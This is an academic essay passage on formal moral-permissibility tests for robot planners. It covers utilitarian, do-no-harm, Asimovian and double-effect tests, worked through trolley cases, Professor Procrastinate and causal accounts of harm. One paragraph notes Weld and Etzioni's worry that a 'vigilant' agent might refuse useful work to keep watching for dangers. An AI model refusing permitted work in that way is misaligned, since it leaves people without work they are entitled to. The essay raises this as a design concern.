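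A planner can lack this feature even if its designers call it deontological. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a "deontic" agent that compares the state its next action would produce with those that other actions would produce. If its norms, which in the test environment concern avoiding hazards, favour one of the other states, it switches to the action that produces that state. The agent therefore ranks outcomes, and it would not reject a useful lie unless the modeller recorded lies in the description of the state.

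Defenders can also reply that the simple test was not meant to be used alone. It is one condition of the double-effect principle, and Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) recommend giving robots several principles. They argue that a plan that passes several of them is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can ask a human for advice when the principles conflict.

This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it means accepting that the test is only a small part of deontology. The constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* also distinguishes doing harm from allowing it and intending harm from foreseeing it. It requires moral principles to be justifiable to each person they apply to, and it provides for thresholds, which deontologists use to set aside a constraint when enough is at stake. The simple test cannot express a threshold, because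 a push with a value of −1 fails whether it saves five people or a million. A modeller can do all of this reasoning herself and write down the result as a number, but she will have no number for an action she forgot to list.

The Kantian tests go further because they can condemn an action that nobody has marked as bad, but they depend on other judgments instead. Olson criticises Lindner and Bentzen for relying on an informal and subjective notion of who is affected by what. But Olson's own test depends on how someone words the maxim. If Karli truthfully describes the murder as destroying a collection of cells, her maxim may pass. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment. The example of the push in three steps raises much the same difficulty.

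Hooker and Kim have a partial answer. They require an agent to state her reasons as generally as she can while still describing how she actually reasons. Their example is an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss and uses his siren even though there is no emergency. His rule passes when stated that narrowly, because the situation is so rare that he could get away with it even if every driver did the same. But he would also use the siren if he were late to pick up his children. His real reason is that it is important to be on time, and if every driver acted on that, the city would crack down and he would no longer get away with it. The requirement exposes artificially narrow reasons, but it doesn't settle how to describe the action itself. Karli could state her reasons honestly and still describe the murder as destroying cells.

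## The utilitarian test: comparing a plan with every alternative

A program can apply the simple deontological test by looking only at the plan's own actions. For a utilitarian test, it also has to know what else the agent could have done. As Lindner and colleagues define it, a plan with the final state *s*ₙ is permissible if and only if

*u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every reachable state *s*′.

A state is reachable if some sequence of the agent's actions leads to it. In the worst case the program has to search through all reachable states, so this test requires far more computation than the deontological one.

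In both trolley cases, acting has a total utility of 4 and doing nothing has a total of −4, so the bystander must pull the lever in one and push the heavy man in the other. In their 2018 version, Lindner and colleagues explain that their form of act utilitarianism disregards what the agent causes and what she intends.

Since plans that tie for best all pass, the bystander may also pull the lever and then pull it again once the trolley has entered the left track. The second pull is pointless, but the total is still 4.

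The comparison does not depend on the agent's goal. Suppose the bystander at the switch wants only to keep the man on the side track alive. She can do so by doing nothing, but that scores −4, and every plan that scores 4 kills him, so no plan that achieves her goal is permissible. An ordinary planner takes the goal as given and looks for a way to reach it, whereas under this test the agent may have to give up the goal.

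### Which states count as reachable

Everyone is alive at the start of the switch case, so the starting state is worth 1 + 5 = 6. Planning researchers normally count the starting state as reachable, because the agent gets there by taking no steps. If we read the definition that way, pulling the lever fails, since 4 is less than 6. Doing nothing fails too, so the test permits no plan. The footbridge case also starts at 6 and has the same problem.

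Lindner and colleagues clearly don't intend this. They point out that the trolley will advance anyway, which leaves only two kinds of outcome, those of acting at once and those of not acting. Their rule for carrying out plans supports this reading, because it adds empty actions to a short plan until the last timed event has happened. We can state the intended test more exactly by comparing final states only:

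*u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′ₘ) for every sequence of actions π′ that the agent could carry out,

where *s*′ₘ is the state after π′ and all the timed outside events.

The correction matters only when events are still to come. If the household robot turns the heating off to repair the boiler and then stops, the heating stays off, so the halfway state is one of the possible outcomes. The shorter switch encoding by Krarup and colleagues has no outside events either. Its starting state includes the fact that the five will die, so that state is worth −5 + 1 = −4, and pulling passes even on the literal reading.

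Because the test compares final states, its verdict also depends on when the modeller's last event takes place. Suppose she has the trolley advance at time 1 but forgets to have it advance again at time 2. The trolley enters one track or the other, nobody dies, and every course of action scores 6. Pulling the lever and leaving it alone would then both be permissible.

### What the final total leaves out

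The test does not count harm that the agent causes and later undoes. Suppose a robot has to bring Ben his medicine. It can go through the garden, where it will disturb nobody, or through the hall, where it will knock Anna over and hurt her. It can treat her afterwards, and she will recover completely. Delivering the medicine is worth 3, Anna being well is worth 2 and Anna being hurt is worth −2. Both routes end with the medicine delivered and Anna well, so both total 5 and pass.

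A utilitarian should object to this. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč, 2016) defines hedonistic utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as great an overall balance of pleasure over pain as any alternative. Anna's pain counts toward that balance even if it has ended by the time the robot finishes.

The modeller can correct this with a permanent record of the injury, which Lindner and colleagues call a special harm fact. In this example, it is a variable for whether Anna has ever been hurt. Going through the hall changes it from "no" to "yes", and no action changes it back. If "yes" is worth −1, the totals become:

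| Course of action | Total without the record | Total with the record |
|---|---|---|
| hall, deliver, treat Anna | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| garden, deliver | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| do nothing | 2 | 2 |

Now only the garden route passes. If the garden gate were locked, the robot would have to go through the hall, since 4 is still more than 2. The record therefore counts against the hall route without ruling it out. The modeller has to decide how much to subtract for it, and if she subtracted more than 3, a locked gate would mean that the robot had to stay where it was and leave Ben without his medicine.

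A yes-or-no record treats a minute of pain and a year of pain alike. The modeller could count the hours instead, but only up to a fixed limit, because each variable in SAS+ has a finite list of values.

The modeller can handle the order of events in a similar way. A robot nurse might give a painkiller and then set a broken arm, or set the arm first. The patient ends up with a set arm and no pain in either case, so the final totals are equal. They differ only if the model contains a lasting fact such as "the patient felt the arm being set".

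The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose one plan leaves Anna and Ben with a welfare of 5 each, while another leaves Anna with 9 and Ben with 1. Both total 10, so both are permissible if no available plan has a higher total. The formula matches the theory here, since a utilitarian of Markoč's kind cares only about the overall balance. A modeller who gives inequality its own negative value is testing plans against a different moral theory, whereas recording Anna's pain brings the formula closer to utilitarianism.

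### Starting a plan that one will not finish

A plan may pass because of what its last step achieves, even though the agent will never take that step. Philosophers illustrate this problem with the case of Professor Procrastinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith devised the case in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), and Baker retells their version in *Knowing Yourself*. The professor is invited to review a friend's book. He could write the best review, but he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. The book would then get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody else will write a less perceptive review.

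Nothing prevents him from writing. As Baker puts it, he suffers from a vice and not a compulsion. Actualists say he should decline, because they judge each option by what he would do if he took it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

Suppose the professor's review is worth 10, the other reviewer's 5 and no review 0. The professor's actions are "accept", "decline" and "write", and he can write only if he has accepted. Accepting and then writing totals 10, so it passes. Declining totals 5 and accepting without writing totals 0, so both fail because he could reach 10. The test is possibilist because it compares each plan with everything the agent could do and ignores what he would do. Cohen and Timmerman observe in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* that consequentialists often assume possibilism without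 saying so, and the formal definition fits that pattern.

The test applies only to complete courses of action, so it doesn't determine whether "accept" is permissible as a first step. A natural extension is to permit a step if it belongs to some permissible plan. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal proposed much the same rule around 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes their papers as perhaps the earliest defences of possibilism.

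Hector-Neri Castañeda argued in 1968 that utilitarianism contradicts itself. Suppose it is best for a teacher to open the window and shut the door. Then he ought to do each of them. But if what one ought to do must be better than every alternative, each action has to be better than the other, which is impossible. Lars Bergström replied that two actions are alternatives only if one cannot do both. The formal test avoids the contradiction in the same way, because it never compares one part of a plan with another.

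A modeller who prefers actualism can keep the definition and change the encoding. If she removes "write" from the professor's list of actions, the best total he can reach is 5, and he must decline. Baker asks whether an agent's own will is part of the situation he faces. Anyone who encodes the case in planning notation has to answer, because they must either list writing as one of the professor's actions or treat his failure to write as a fixed feature of the world.

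Both answers have consequences that are hard to accept. In an example from Cohen and Timmerman, Alice is invited to her former partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, declining and getting on with her research is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. If she accepts, she will freely choose to get drunk. Possibilists say that she must accept, although she will then bring about the worst outcome. They would say the same if she were going to drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians. Actualists avoid this, but in some cases they have to tell a person to murder five people because he would otherwise murder six, even though he could murder nobody.

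Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism also makes incompatible demands. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces, they accept that the professor ought to say no and that he ought to say yes and then write. They reply that each "ought" is relative to a different set of options, and that if he did say yes and write, he would have no obligation to say no, because it would no longer be true that he would fail to write. The formal test never produces such a conflict, because it uses a single set of options containing everything the agent could do.

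Possibilists respond to the wedding case by distinguishing what Alice ought to do without qualification, which is to go and stay sober, from what she ought to do *given* that she would drink, which is to decline. A program can imitate this by running the test twice, once with all the agent's actions and once without the step that the agent will not take. For the professor, the results would be that he ought to accept and write, and that if he isn't going to write, he ought to decline.

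For many planning programs the two views agree, because a program that stores a plan and carries it out will do what it could do. They also agree about interruptions that the agent does not choose. Suppose the robot repairing the boiler turns off the heating and its owner then calls it away for good. If the model includes this outside event, starting the repair fails on either view. But if the robot itself tends to drop long jobs when a new one comes up, it is in the professor's position. Its designers would be reckless to let it start the repair on the basis of a final state they don't expect it to reach.

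### The best outcome or a good enough one

The utilitarian test forbids every plan that falls short of the best, however small the difference. A weaker test could ask only for a good enough outcome. Lindner and colleagues use one as the proportionality condition of their double-effect principle:

*u*(*s*ₙ) > 0.

The two tests agree on the original trolley cases but disagree when the bystander has a third option. Suppose two men are on the side track, worth 2 alive and −2 dead, and the bystander can also stop the trolley by throwing herself in front of it. Her life is worth 1 and her death −1.

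| Course of action | Total | Best reachable? | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| throw herself in front of the trolley | 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 | yes | yes |
| pull the lever | 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 | no | yes |
| do nothing | −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 | no | no |

The utilitarian test requires her to kill herself. The weaker test lets her choose between that and pulling the lever, so it is consistent with the common belief that giving up one's life for others is admirable but not a duty.

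The weaker test permits too much in other cases. Suppose that, in the original switch case, the bystander has time after pulling the lever to shout a warning that would make the man on the side track step clear. Pulling and shouting totals 6, and pulling alone totals 4. The weaker test permits her to pull the lever and let him die without a warning, even though shouting would require no sacrifice from her. The utilitarian test forbids this, and surely it should. To distinguish the two cases, a formula would have to give special weight to the agent's own sacrifice, but both tests count her life like anyone else's.

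The weaker test depends on where the modeller puts zero, so an irrelevant fact can change its result. Suppose the model of the switch case includes a distant earthquake worth −10, which the bystander cannot affect. Pulling the lever now totals −6 and doing nothing totals −14. The utilitarian test still requires her to pull, but the weaker test forbids both options.

A modeller could avoid this by requiring a plan to end at least as well as doing nothing. The earthquake then affects both outcomes equally, and pulling the lever passes. But doing nothing would also always pass, even with five people on the track.

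## Do-no-harm tests: when a plan counts as the cause of harm

Comparing a plan with doing nothing gives a much stricter test if we compare individual harms instead of totals. Lindner and colleagues define the do-no-harm principle in this way. A plan with the final state *s*ₙ is permissible if and only if, for every fact *f* that holds in *s*ₙ and has *u*(*f*) < 0,

*f* also holds in the final state of every sub-plan.

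A sub-plan is the plan with any of its actions replaced by the empty action.

The bystander therefore may not pull the lever or push the heavy man, because in each case the man who dies would have lived if she had left that action out. Saving five people makes no difference, because the test never weighs one fact against another. Doing nothing always passes, because there are no actions to leave out.

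### Why the test covers every subset of actions

Suppose a gardening robot sprays a hedge with two pesticides, either of which is enough to kill the neighbour's bees.

| Actions kept | The bees at the end |
|---|---|
| both sprays | dead |
| first spray only | dead |
| second spray only | dead |
| neither | alive |

If the program left out one action at a time, the bees would still die in each case, so neither spray would appear to make a difference. It has to leave out both sprays to show that the robot killed them.

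Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would detect the harm the robot causes here but miss other harms. Suppose Ben has a headache. A robot cures it with a painkiller, then drills a hole in the wall beside him, which brings the headache back. Ben would also have had a headache if the robot had done nothing, but without the drilling he would have been well. Lindner and colleagues check arbitrary parts of the plan because one action can remove a harm and a later one can restore it. A plan with *n* actions has up to 2ⁿ versions to check, so ten actions can give 1,024.

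### Harm that any other plan would have avoided

The Asimovian principle has the same form but compares the plan with more alternatives. Every bad fact in the plan's final state must also hold in the final state of every other sequence of actions the agent could carry out.

Any plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test. If a plan passes the Asimovian test, no action sequence available to the agent avoids any of the harms in the plan's final state. Every sub-plan is one of those sequences, since skipping an action amounts to doing nothing for a step. So no sub-plan avoids any of those harms, and the plan passes the do-no-harm test. The converse is false. A bystander who leaves the switch alone passes the do-no-harm test but could have saved the five, and so fails the Asimovian test.

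The proof works only if the alternatives include action sequences that miss the goal. Lindner and colleagues write "alternative plan", but they normally use "plan" for a sequence that reaches the goal. If alternatives had to reach the goal, the Asimovian principle would permit pulling the lever, because every plan that saves the five kills the man on the side track. Pulling would then pass the supposedly stricter test and fail the weaker one. Their procedure for checking the principle does not require alternatives to reach the goal, so they evidently mean any sequence.

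On this reading, no course of action passes in either trolley case. The test applies to each harm separately, so a plan can fail even though no single alternative saves everyone. If the bystander at the switch could also warn the man in time, only pulling the switch and warning him would pass.

The same thing happens in less dramatic cases. A robot that has time to treat Anna's headache or Ben's, but not both, has no permissible plan. A modeller could relax the principle so that it forbids a plan only if some alternative avoids one of that plan's harms without adding another. The robot could then treat either patient, and the bystander could either pull the lever or leave it alone.

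### Comparing with the start instead

Planning researchers had tried to formalise Asimov's law long before this. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software robot that someone tells to reduce disk use below 90 per cent, and that does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint, both of which compare later states with the starting state:

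- **dont-disturb:** if a condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every action in the plan.
- **restore:** if a condition holds at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal. If it protects files that have no backup on tape, the robot must copy such a file to tape before deleting it, or refuse to delete it. A restore constraint, which covers tidying up, such as compressing files again after searching them, has lower priority than the goal.

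Suppose the protected conditions are that Anna is unhurt and that Ben has no headache. The verdicts then differ as follows.

| What the robot does | Do-no-harm | dont-disturb | restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| cures the headache Ben had at the start, then brings it back | fails | passes | passes |
| hurts Anna, then heals her completely | passes | fails | passes |
| hurts Anna and leaves her hurt | fails | fails | fails, unless the goal requires it |

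The do-no-harm verdict on Ben seems right to me. A doctor who cures a patient's limp and breaks his leg a week later has harmed him, even if the patient ends up limping as before. Dont-disturb does better on Anna's case, although Lindner and colleagues can get the same result by adding a lasting record of her injury.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent is the only cause of change, so comparing a plan's final state with the initial state is the same as comparing it with the result of doing nothing. This assumption fails in the switch case because the trolley is already moving. Everyone is alive at the start, so if we protected all six lives with dont-disturb, the bystander would violate it whatever she did.

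Sarmiento and colleagues point out a related error. Suppose a hitman shoots the man on the side track before the trolley is diverted. Comparing the start with the end would wrongly attribute his death to the bystander at the switch. The do-no-harm test avoids this error because the hitman's shot counts as an outside event, so the man dies whether or not she pulls the lever.

Weld and Etzioni also considered "vigilant" agents, which prevent people from harming themselves. They expected users to find such agents extremely annoying, and worried that an agent might refuse useful work to keep looking for dangers. The Asimovian principle carries a similar risk, since an agent must give up its goal whenever pursuing it means failing to prevent some other harm.

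### Killing a man who is about to die

The reasoning that clears the bystander of the hitman's killing can also clear a killer. Suppose a trolley is heading for a man who cannot get off the track, and there is no lever. A gunman wants the man's watch, which he can take only once the man is dead. He plans to shoot the man and then take the watch. The trolley enters the man's stretch of track at time 1 and kills him at time 2 if he is still alive. The man's death has a value of −1, his survival 1, and the watch 0.

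| Actions kept | The man after step 1 | The man after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| shoot, take the watch | dead | dead |
| shoot | dead | dead |
| take the watch | alive | dead; the program skips the theft |
| neither | alive | dead |

The man is dead at the end of every sub-plan, so the plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle. It also passes the Asimovian test, because the gunman has no way to save him, and the utilitarian test, because every course of action totals −1. The simple deontological test can forbid the plan only if the modeller has marked shooting as bad.

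If the gunman could divert the trolley onto an empty track, the Asimovian and utilitarian tests would forbid the shooting. The do-no-harm test would still permit it, because diverting the trolley is not part of his plan and so does not appear in any sub-plan.

A modeller could record whether the man was already dead after step 1 and give that fact a negative value. Without the shot he would still be alive at that point, so the plan would fail. But this counts only the moment of life he lost by being shot before the trolley hit him. If the bullet and the trolley struck at the same time, the record would be the same with or without the shot, and the plan would pass again. Recording "the gunman shot the man" as a bad fact works in both versions, but then the modeller has identified the wrong herself instead of using the test to find it.

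Simultaneous causes are common outside trolley cases. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes medicines, and each discharges enough waste to leave a village without drinking water. If both start production at once, each factory's agent can truthfully say that the village would have lost its water anyway. If we test each agent's plan while treating the other factory as an outside event, both plans pass. Under Sarmiento and colleagues' definition of causation, both factories are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only the loudspeaker factory is a cause.

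### Causal and counterfactual accounts of harm

Philosophers call cases like the gunman's pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can. There are two recent formal accounts of harm that deal with it, and both use causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on others. For the gunman, we can write:

- *S* = 1 if he shoots.
- *T* = 1 if the trolley kills the man, which happens only if he does not shoot, so *T* = 1 − *S*.
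- *D* = 1 if the man dies, which happens if *S* = 1 or *T* = 1.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give the causal account. On their definition, an event rather than some alternative causes one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the first outcome both happened.
2. If the alternative had happened instead, and we hold some chosen set of other variables at their actual values, the second outcome would have followed. The set may be empty.
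3. No smaller part of the event would do.

An event harms a person if it causes an outcome that gives them less utility than both a default level and the outcome it is contrasted with.

In the actual events, *S* = 1, *T* = 0 and *D* = 1. If we change *S* to 0 and let everything else follow, *T* becomes 1 and the man still dies. But condition 2 lets us hold *T* at 0, since the trolley did not kill him. With *S* = 0 and *T* = 0 he lives, so the shot caused his death. If the default is that he stays alive, the shot harmed him.

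Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what the agent did with a default action. When outcomes are certain, their measure is

harm = max(0, utility after the default action − utility after the actual action).

If the default is not shooting, the man dies either way, so the harm is max(0, −1 − (−1)) = 0. Richens and colleagues call this the total harm. They also define a direct harm, which excludes effects that pass through chosen variables. If we exclude the shot's effect on the trolley, *T* stays at 0, the man would survive without the shot, and the direct harm is max(0, 1 − (−1)) = 2.

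Both accounts can therefore condemn the gunman, but Richens and colleagues require someone to choose between total and direct harm. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the question "did he harm him?" is ambiguous. In one example, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars and so prevents Eve from stealing both. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead because Eve is about to torture him to death. The causal models are identical, but most of us would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him and hesitate to say that she harmed him by shooting him. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

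The causal account also depends on modelling choices. Its verdict on the gunman depends on including *T*, a variable for what the trolley itself did to the man. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that such variables build the answer into the model. The objection is weaker for a plan, because the sequence of states already shows that the man was dead before the trolley reached him.

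Richens and colleagues also describe a case where the accounts disagree. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if possible. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The causal account lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The soldier would then have lived if the officer had swum out, so the officer harmed him by staying. But no rescue could have succeeded, and Richens and colleagues find no harm, total or direct. I think they are right about the officer. He passes both the do-no-harm and the Asimovian tests, since he does nothing and could not have saved the soldier.

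### Choosing what to compare with

Each account needs a default action or a default utility, and the do-no-harm test specifies both. The default action is always to do nothing, and the default utility is zero, because only facts with negative values count as harms.

Sometimes the natural comparison is with what the agent had a duty to do, rather than with doing nothing. Richens and colleagues consider a doctor who fails to give a patient the treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies. They compare this with giving the treatment and find that the doctor harmed the patient. The doctor would pass the do-no-harm test, as does everyone who does nothing. A modeller could change this by replacing omitted actions with the actions the agent had a duty to take, instead of with empty actions, but would first have to list those duties.

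In a causal model, inaction can cause harm just as action can. Beckers and colleagues allow that someone who breaks a promise to water a neighbour's plants can cause the plants to die. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) proved in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that, on a closely related definition of cause, a group of agents causes an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that the other agents act as the model prescribes. A bystander who leaves the switch alone could have saved the five, so she causes their deaths in this sense. The do-no-harm test clears her because it only replaces actions with inaction.

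A default can also be too demanding. *Quantifying Harm (2022)*, a companion to the paper by Beckers and colleagues, turns their account into a numerical measure. Richens and colleagues object that the measure compares an action with the best alternative, so a drug that never makes anyone worse off can still count as harming a patient whom another drug would have cured.

A different problem arises when a plan causes a smaller harm to avoid a larger one. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but much less severely than he would have been in the collision.

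Suppose a modeller gives Bob's condition three possible values: unhurt, slightly hurt and badly hurt. Swerving into the fence leaves him slightly hurt. Without the swerve he would be badly hurt instead, so the do-no-harm test counts the swerve as the cause of his being slightly hurt and forbids it. If the modeller instead uses one variable for whether he is hurt at all and another for whether he is badly hurt, the swerve passes, because he is hurt with or without it. The verdict can therefore depend on the choice of variables, even when both encodings describe the accident correctly.

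Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the alternative would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, and he is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him. The two sides can then argue about whether he could have avoided it.

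All these comparisons require a model of what would have happened otherwise. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer cannot work out from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause. A planner that uses an explicit description has an advantage here, because people can inspect the model behind its verdicts.

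### Which action made the harm true

The gunman's shot changes the man from alive to dead, whereas the officer changes nothing by staying on the bank. Neither account of harm uses this difference directly, but some researchers who study causes in sequences of actions start from it.

Liu and Belle remove the opening part of a sequence of actions, skip any later actions that have become impossible, and check whether the effect still occurs. This is close to the rule that Lindner and colleagues use, and it has the same difficulty with pre-emption. If a robot picks up one object and then another, and the effect is holding at least one of them, Liu and Belle's definition counts both actions together as the cause. They concede that some readers will find this counterintuitive, because the first action had already achieved the effect.

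*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) builds on a definition in which the primary cause of an effect is the action that makes it true, as long as nothing later makes it false again. This gives the more natural answer that the gunman's shot is the primary cause of the man's death. The paper also offers a modified counterfactual check, which removes the cause together with anything it pre-empted. In this case, the check removes both the shot and the trolley, and the man lives.

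Their own contribution concerns effects that develop gradually. In their example, a reactor's core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe bursts at second 5, and the temperature starts rising by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at second 15, when the core has reached 300 degrees, and the rise speeds up to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at second 20, and the core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The measurement is the last action before the core passes 1,000 degrees, but it doesn't affect the temperature. The definition correctly identifies the cooling failure as the cause.

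We could forbid any plan that contains the primary cause of a harm. That would rule out the gunman's plan, but it would permit the bystander to pull the lever, because the primary cause of the death on the side track is the trolley's movement. To count her pull as a cause of harm, we also have to include indirect causes, the earlier actions that made the primary cause possible or effective.

A do-no-harm test that counts indirect causes is too strict. Khan and colleagues describe a cooling system that fails, is repaired and fails again. Since only a working system can fail, the repair counts as a cause of the second failure. The test would therefore forbid an engineer to repair anything she knew would later break. The counterfactual test permits the repair, because without it the system would have stayed broken, but it permits the gunman's shot on the same grounds.

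## Telling harm used as a means from harm as a side effect

The gunman's plan to shoot a man for his watch passes the do-no-harm test because the trolley would have killed the man anyway. But he can take the watch only if the man is dead, so the death is a means to his goal. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids plans that use harm as a means.

To apply it, Lindner and colleagues need an exact definition of a means. A fact *m* is a means to a goal fact *e* if and only if

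1. *e* holds in the plan's final state, and
2. there are some actions in the plan such that, if *m* were no longer one of their effects, *e* would not hold in the final state.

A plan is permissible if and only if no fact with a negative value that holds in the final state is a means to a goal fact.

This test keeps every action in the plan but removes one effect, whereas the do-no-harm test removes actions. Suppose the gunman's shot no longer kills the man. The man is still alive when the gunman reaches for the watch, so the program skips the theft. The trolley kills the man a moment later, but the gunman doesn't get the watch. The death is therefore a means to getting the watch, and the plan fails the test.

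In the footbridge case, the push makes the heavy man "dead on the track". If that effect is removed, he is still on the bridge at time 1 and the five die, so pushing fails the test too. In the switch case, the five live whether or not the man on the side track dies, so the bystander may pull the lever.

The definition also covers harm that is itself the goal. If a poisoner wants only his victim's death, removing the death from the poison's effects defeats his goal, so the death counts as a means to itself.

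### Why the program removes only some occurrences

The second condition refers to "some actions" because several actions can have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan whose goal is for an object in a room to be visible. One action switches on a lamp and another lights a candle, and either makes the room bright. If we remove brightness from the effects of one action, the other still lights the room. The object becomes invisible only if we remove brightness from the effects of both.

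The program has to try removing every selection of occurrences, because removing them all at once can hide the difference they make, as a second example shows. An action presses a switch, and an outside event then flips the light and releases the switch. Suppose the light is on, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the plan contains two presses, so the light goes off and comes on again. If neither action presses the switch, the light stays on, and the pressing seems to make no difference. If only one of them does, the light ends up off and the goal is not met.

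This works when the duplicate causes produce the same fact, as the lamp and the candle do, but it fails when they produce different facts. Suppose two heavy men stand on the footbridge, either of whom could stop the trolley with his body, and the bystander pushes both off with one shove. Each man has his own variable, so the two deaths are separate facts. If we remove the first man's death, the second man still stops the trolley, and vice versa. Neither death is a means by the definition, so the plan passes the test, although a plan to push only one man would fail it. To prevent this, the program would have to remove several harmful facts at once.

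### Passing the do-no-harm test and failing this one

A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still fail this one. This test sounds more lenient, because it tolerates side effects while the do-no-harm test forbids all avoidable harm. The gunman's plan is one example, and Lindner and colleagues give another in abstract symbols. The following story has the same structure.

A door unlocks at noon if the hall lamp and the heating in Ben's room are both on or both off. A boiler fault will turn off Ben's heating at noon for the rest of the day, which has a value of −1. The lamp and the heating both start on. A robot that wants the door unlocked turns both off with a single action.

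| | Lamp at noon | Heating just before noon | Door | Heating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot acts | off | off | unlocked | off |
| the robot does nothing | on | on | unlocked | off |
| the robot acts, but without the effect "heating off" | off | on | locked | off |

Ben ends up cold even if the robot does nothing, so the plan passes the do-no-harm test. But once the robot has turned off the lamp, the door will unlock only if the heating is off too. Ben's cold room is therefore a means of unlocking the door, and the plan fails the do-no-instrumental-harm test.

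### Harm that the test does not examine

The program checks only the harms still present in the final state. Suppose a robot twists Anna's arm until she hands over a key, then treats the arm so that it heals completely. Her pain is a means to getting the key, but it is over by the end, so the plan passes.

A permanent record of the injury does not make the plan fail the test, because the record is not a means. If we remove it from the effects of twisting Anna's arm, she is still in pain and still hands over the key. Her pain is a means, but it does not make the plan fail either, because it does not last.

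A better remedy would be to check every harm that holds at any point in the plan, but the test would then forbid a good deal of ordinary medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who probes a patient's teeth and uses her reports of pain to find the bad one. Most of us think this is fine because the patient has agreed to it and benefits from it. A test that covered temporary harm would need to account for both consent and benefit.

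The definition also leaves out harm done by outside events, because the program removes effects only from the plan's own actions. Suppose an agent plants a time bomb in a city so that the deaths of civilians will frighten the enemy into surrendering. If the modeller treats the explosion as an outside event, the agent's action has no deaths to remove, so the plan passes the test. In their 2018 version, Lindner and colleagues began with a preliminary definition that also covered the effects of outside events. Under that definition, the plan fails the test, because the enemy fights on if the deaths are removed from the explosion. The broader definition still permits the bystander to pull the lever, because the five survive even if the trolley doesn't kill the man.

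### Rival definitions of a means

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) test for side effects by removing objects instead of effects. One effect is a mere side effect of achieving another if the second could still occur without the objects involved in the first. In their example, someone throws a stone at a window and breaks it. Without the stone the window would not break, so the throw is more than a side effect. Their printed formula keeps only the statements about the removed objects, but their explanation shows that they meant to discard those and keep the rest.

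In their footbridge case, pushing one person in front of the trolley saves two. Without that person nothing would stop the trolley, so his death is a means of saving them. In the switch case, the two would survive even if nobody were on the side track, so a death there is a side effect. They do not treat pushing as forbidden in itself, so only the condition on means separates the two cases.

For planning programs, they also suggest a simpler rule. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. Lindner and colleagues use their tea-serving robot to show a flaw in this rule. If the robot serves Bob and then Alice, Bob's wanting tea counts as a means to Alice's having tea, because it is a precondition of serving Bob. If the robot serves Alice first, her wanting tea counts as a means to his having it. The rule also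 gives the wrong answer in the footbridge case. That plan has only one action, so there is no later action to produce another effect, and the rule doesn't count the heavy man's death as a means.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, trace chains of causes and effects to identify harm used as a means. They were reacting to an earlier program in which the modeller labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional, which gave the program the answer. In their program, an event is undesirable if it violates someone's right, such as the right to life. One event prevents a second if it removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second doesn't happen. An action is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that either causes a desirable event or prevents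 another undesirable one. Two further rules cover actions that achieve good by preventing something desirable.

When the agent pushes an onlooker off the bridge, the train crashes into him, which kills him and stops the train. In Berreby and colleagues' printed output, this crash prevents the crash into the five people, so the push is impermissible. In the switch case, the action is permissible because turning the train prevents the crash into the five, and the crash on the side track prevents nothing.

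Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* uses a counterfactual test closer to Lindner and colleagues'. The program works out which action explains what happened, changes one fact, keeps the rest of the background fixed, and derives what would have followed. A harm is a means if the goal would have failed without it.

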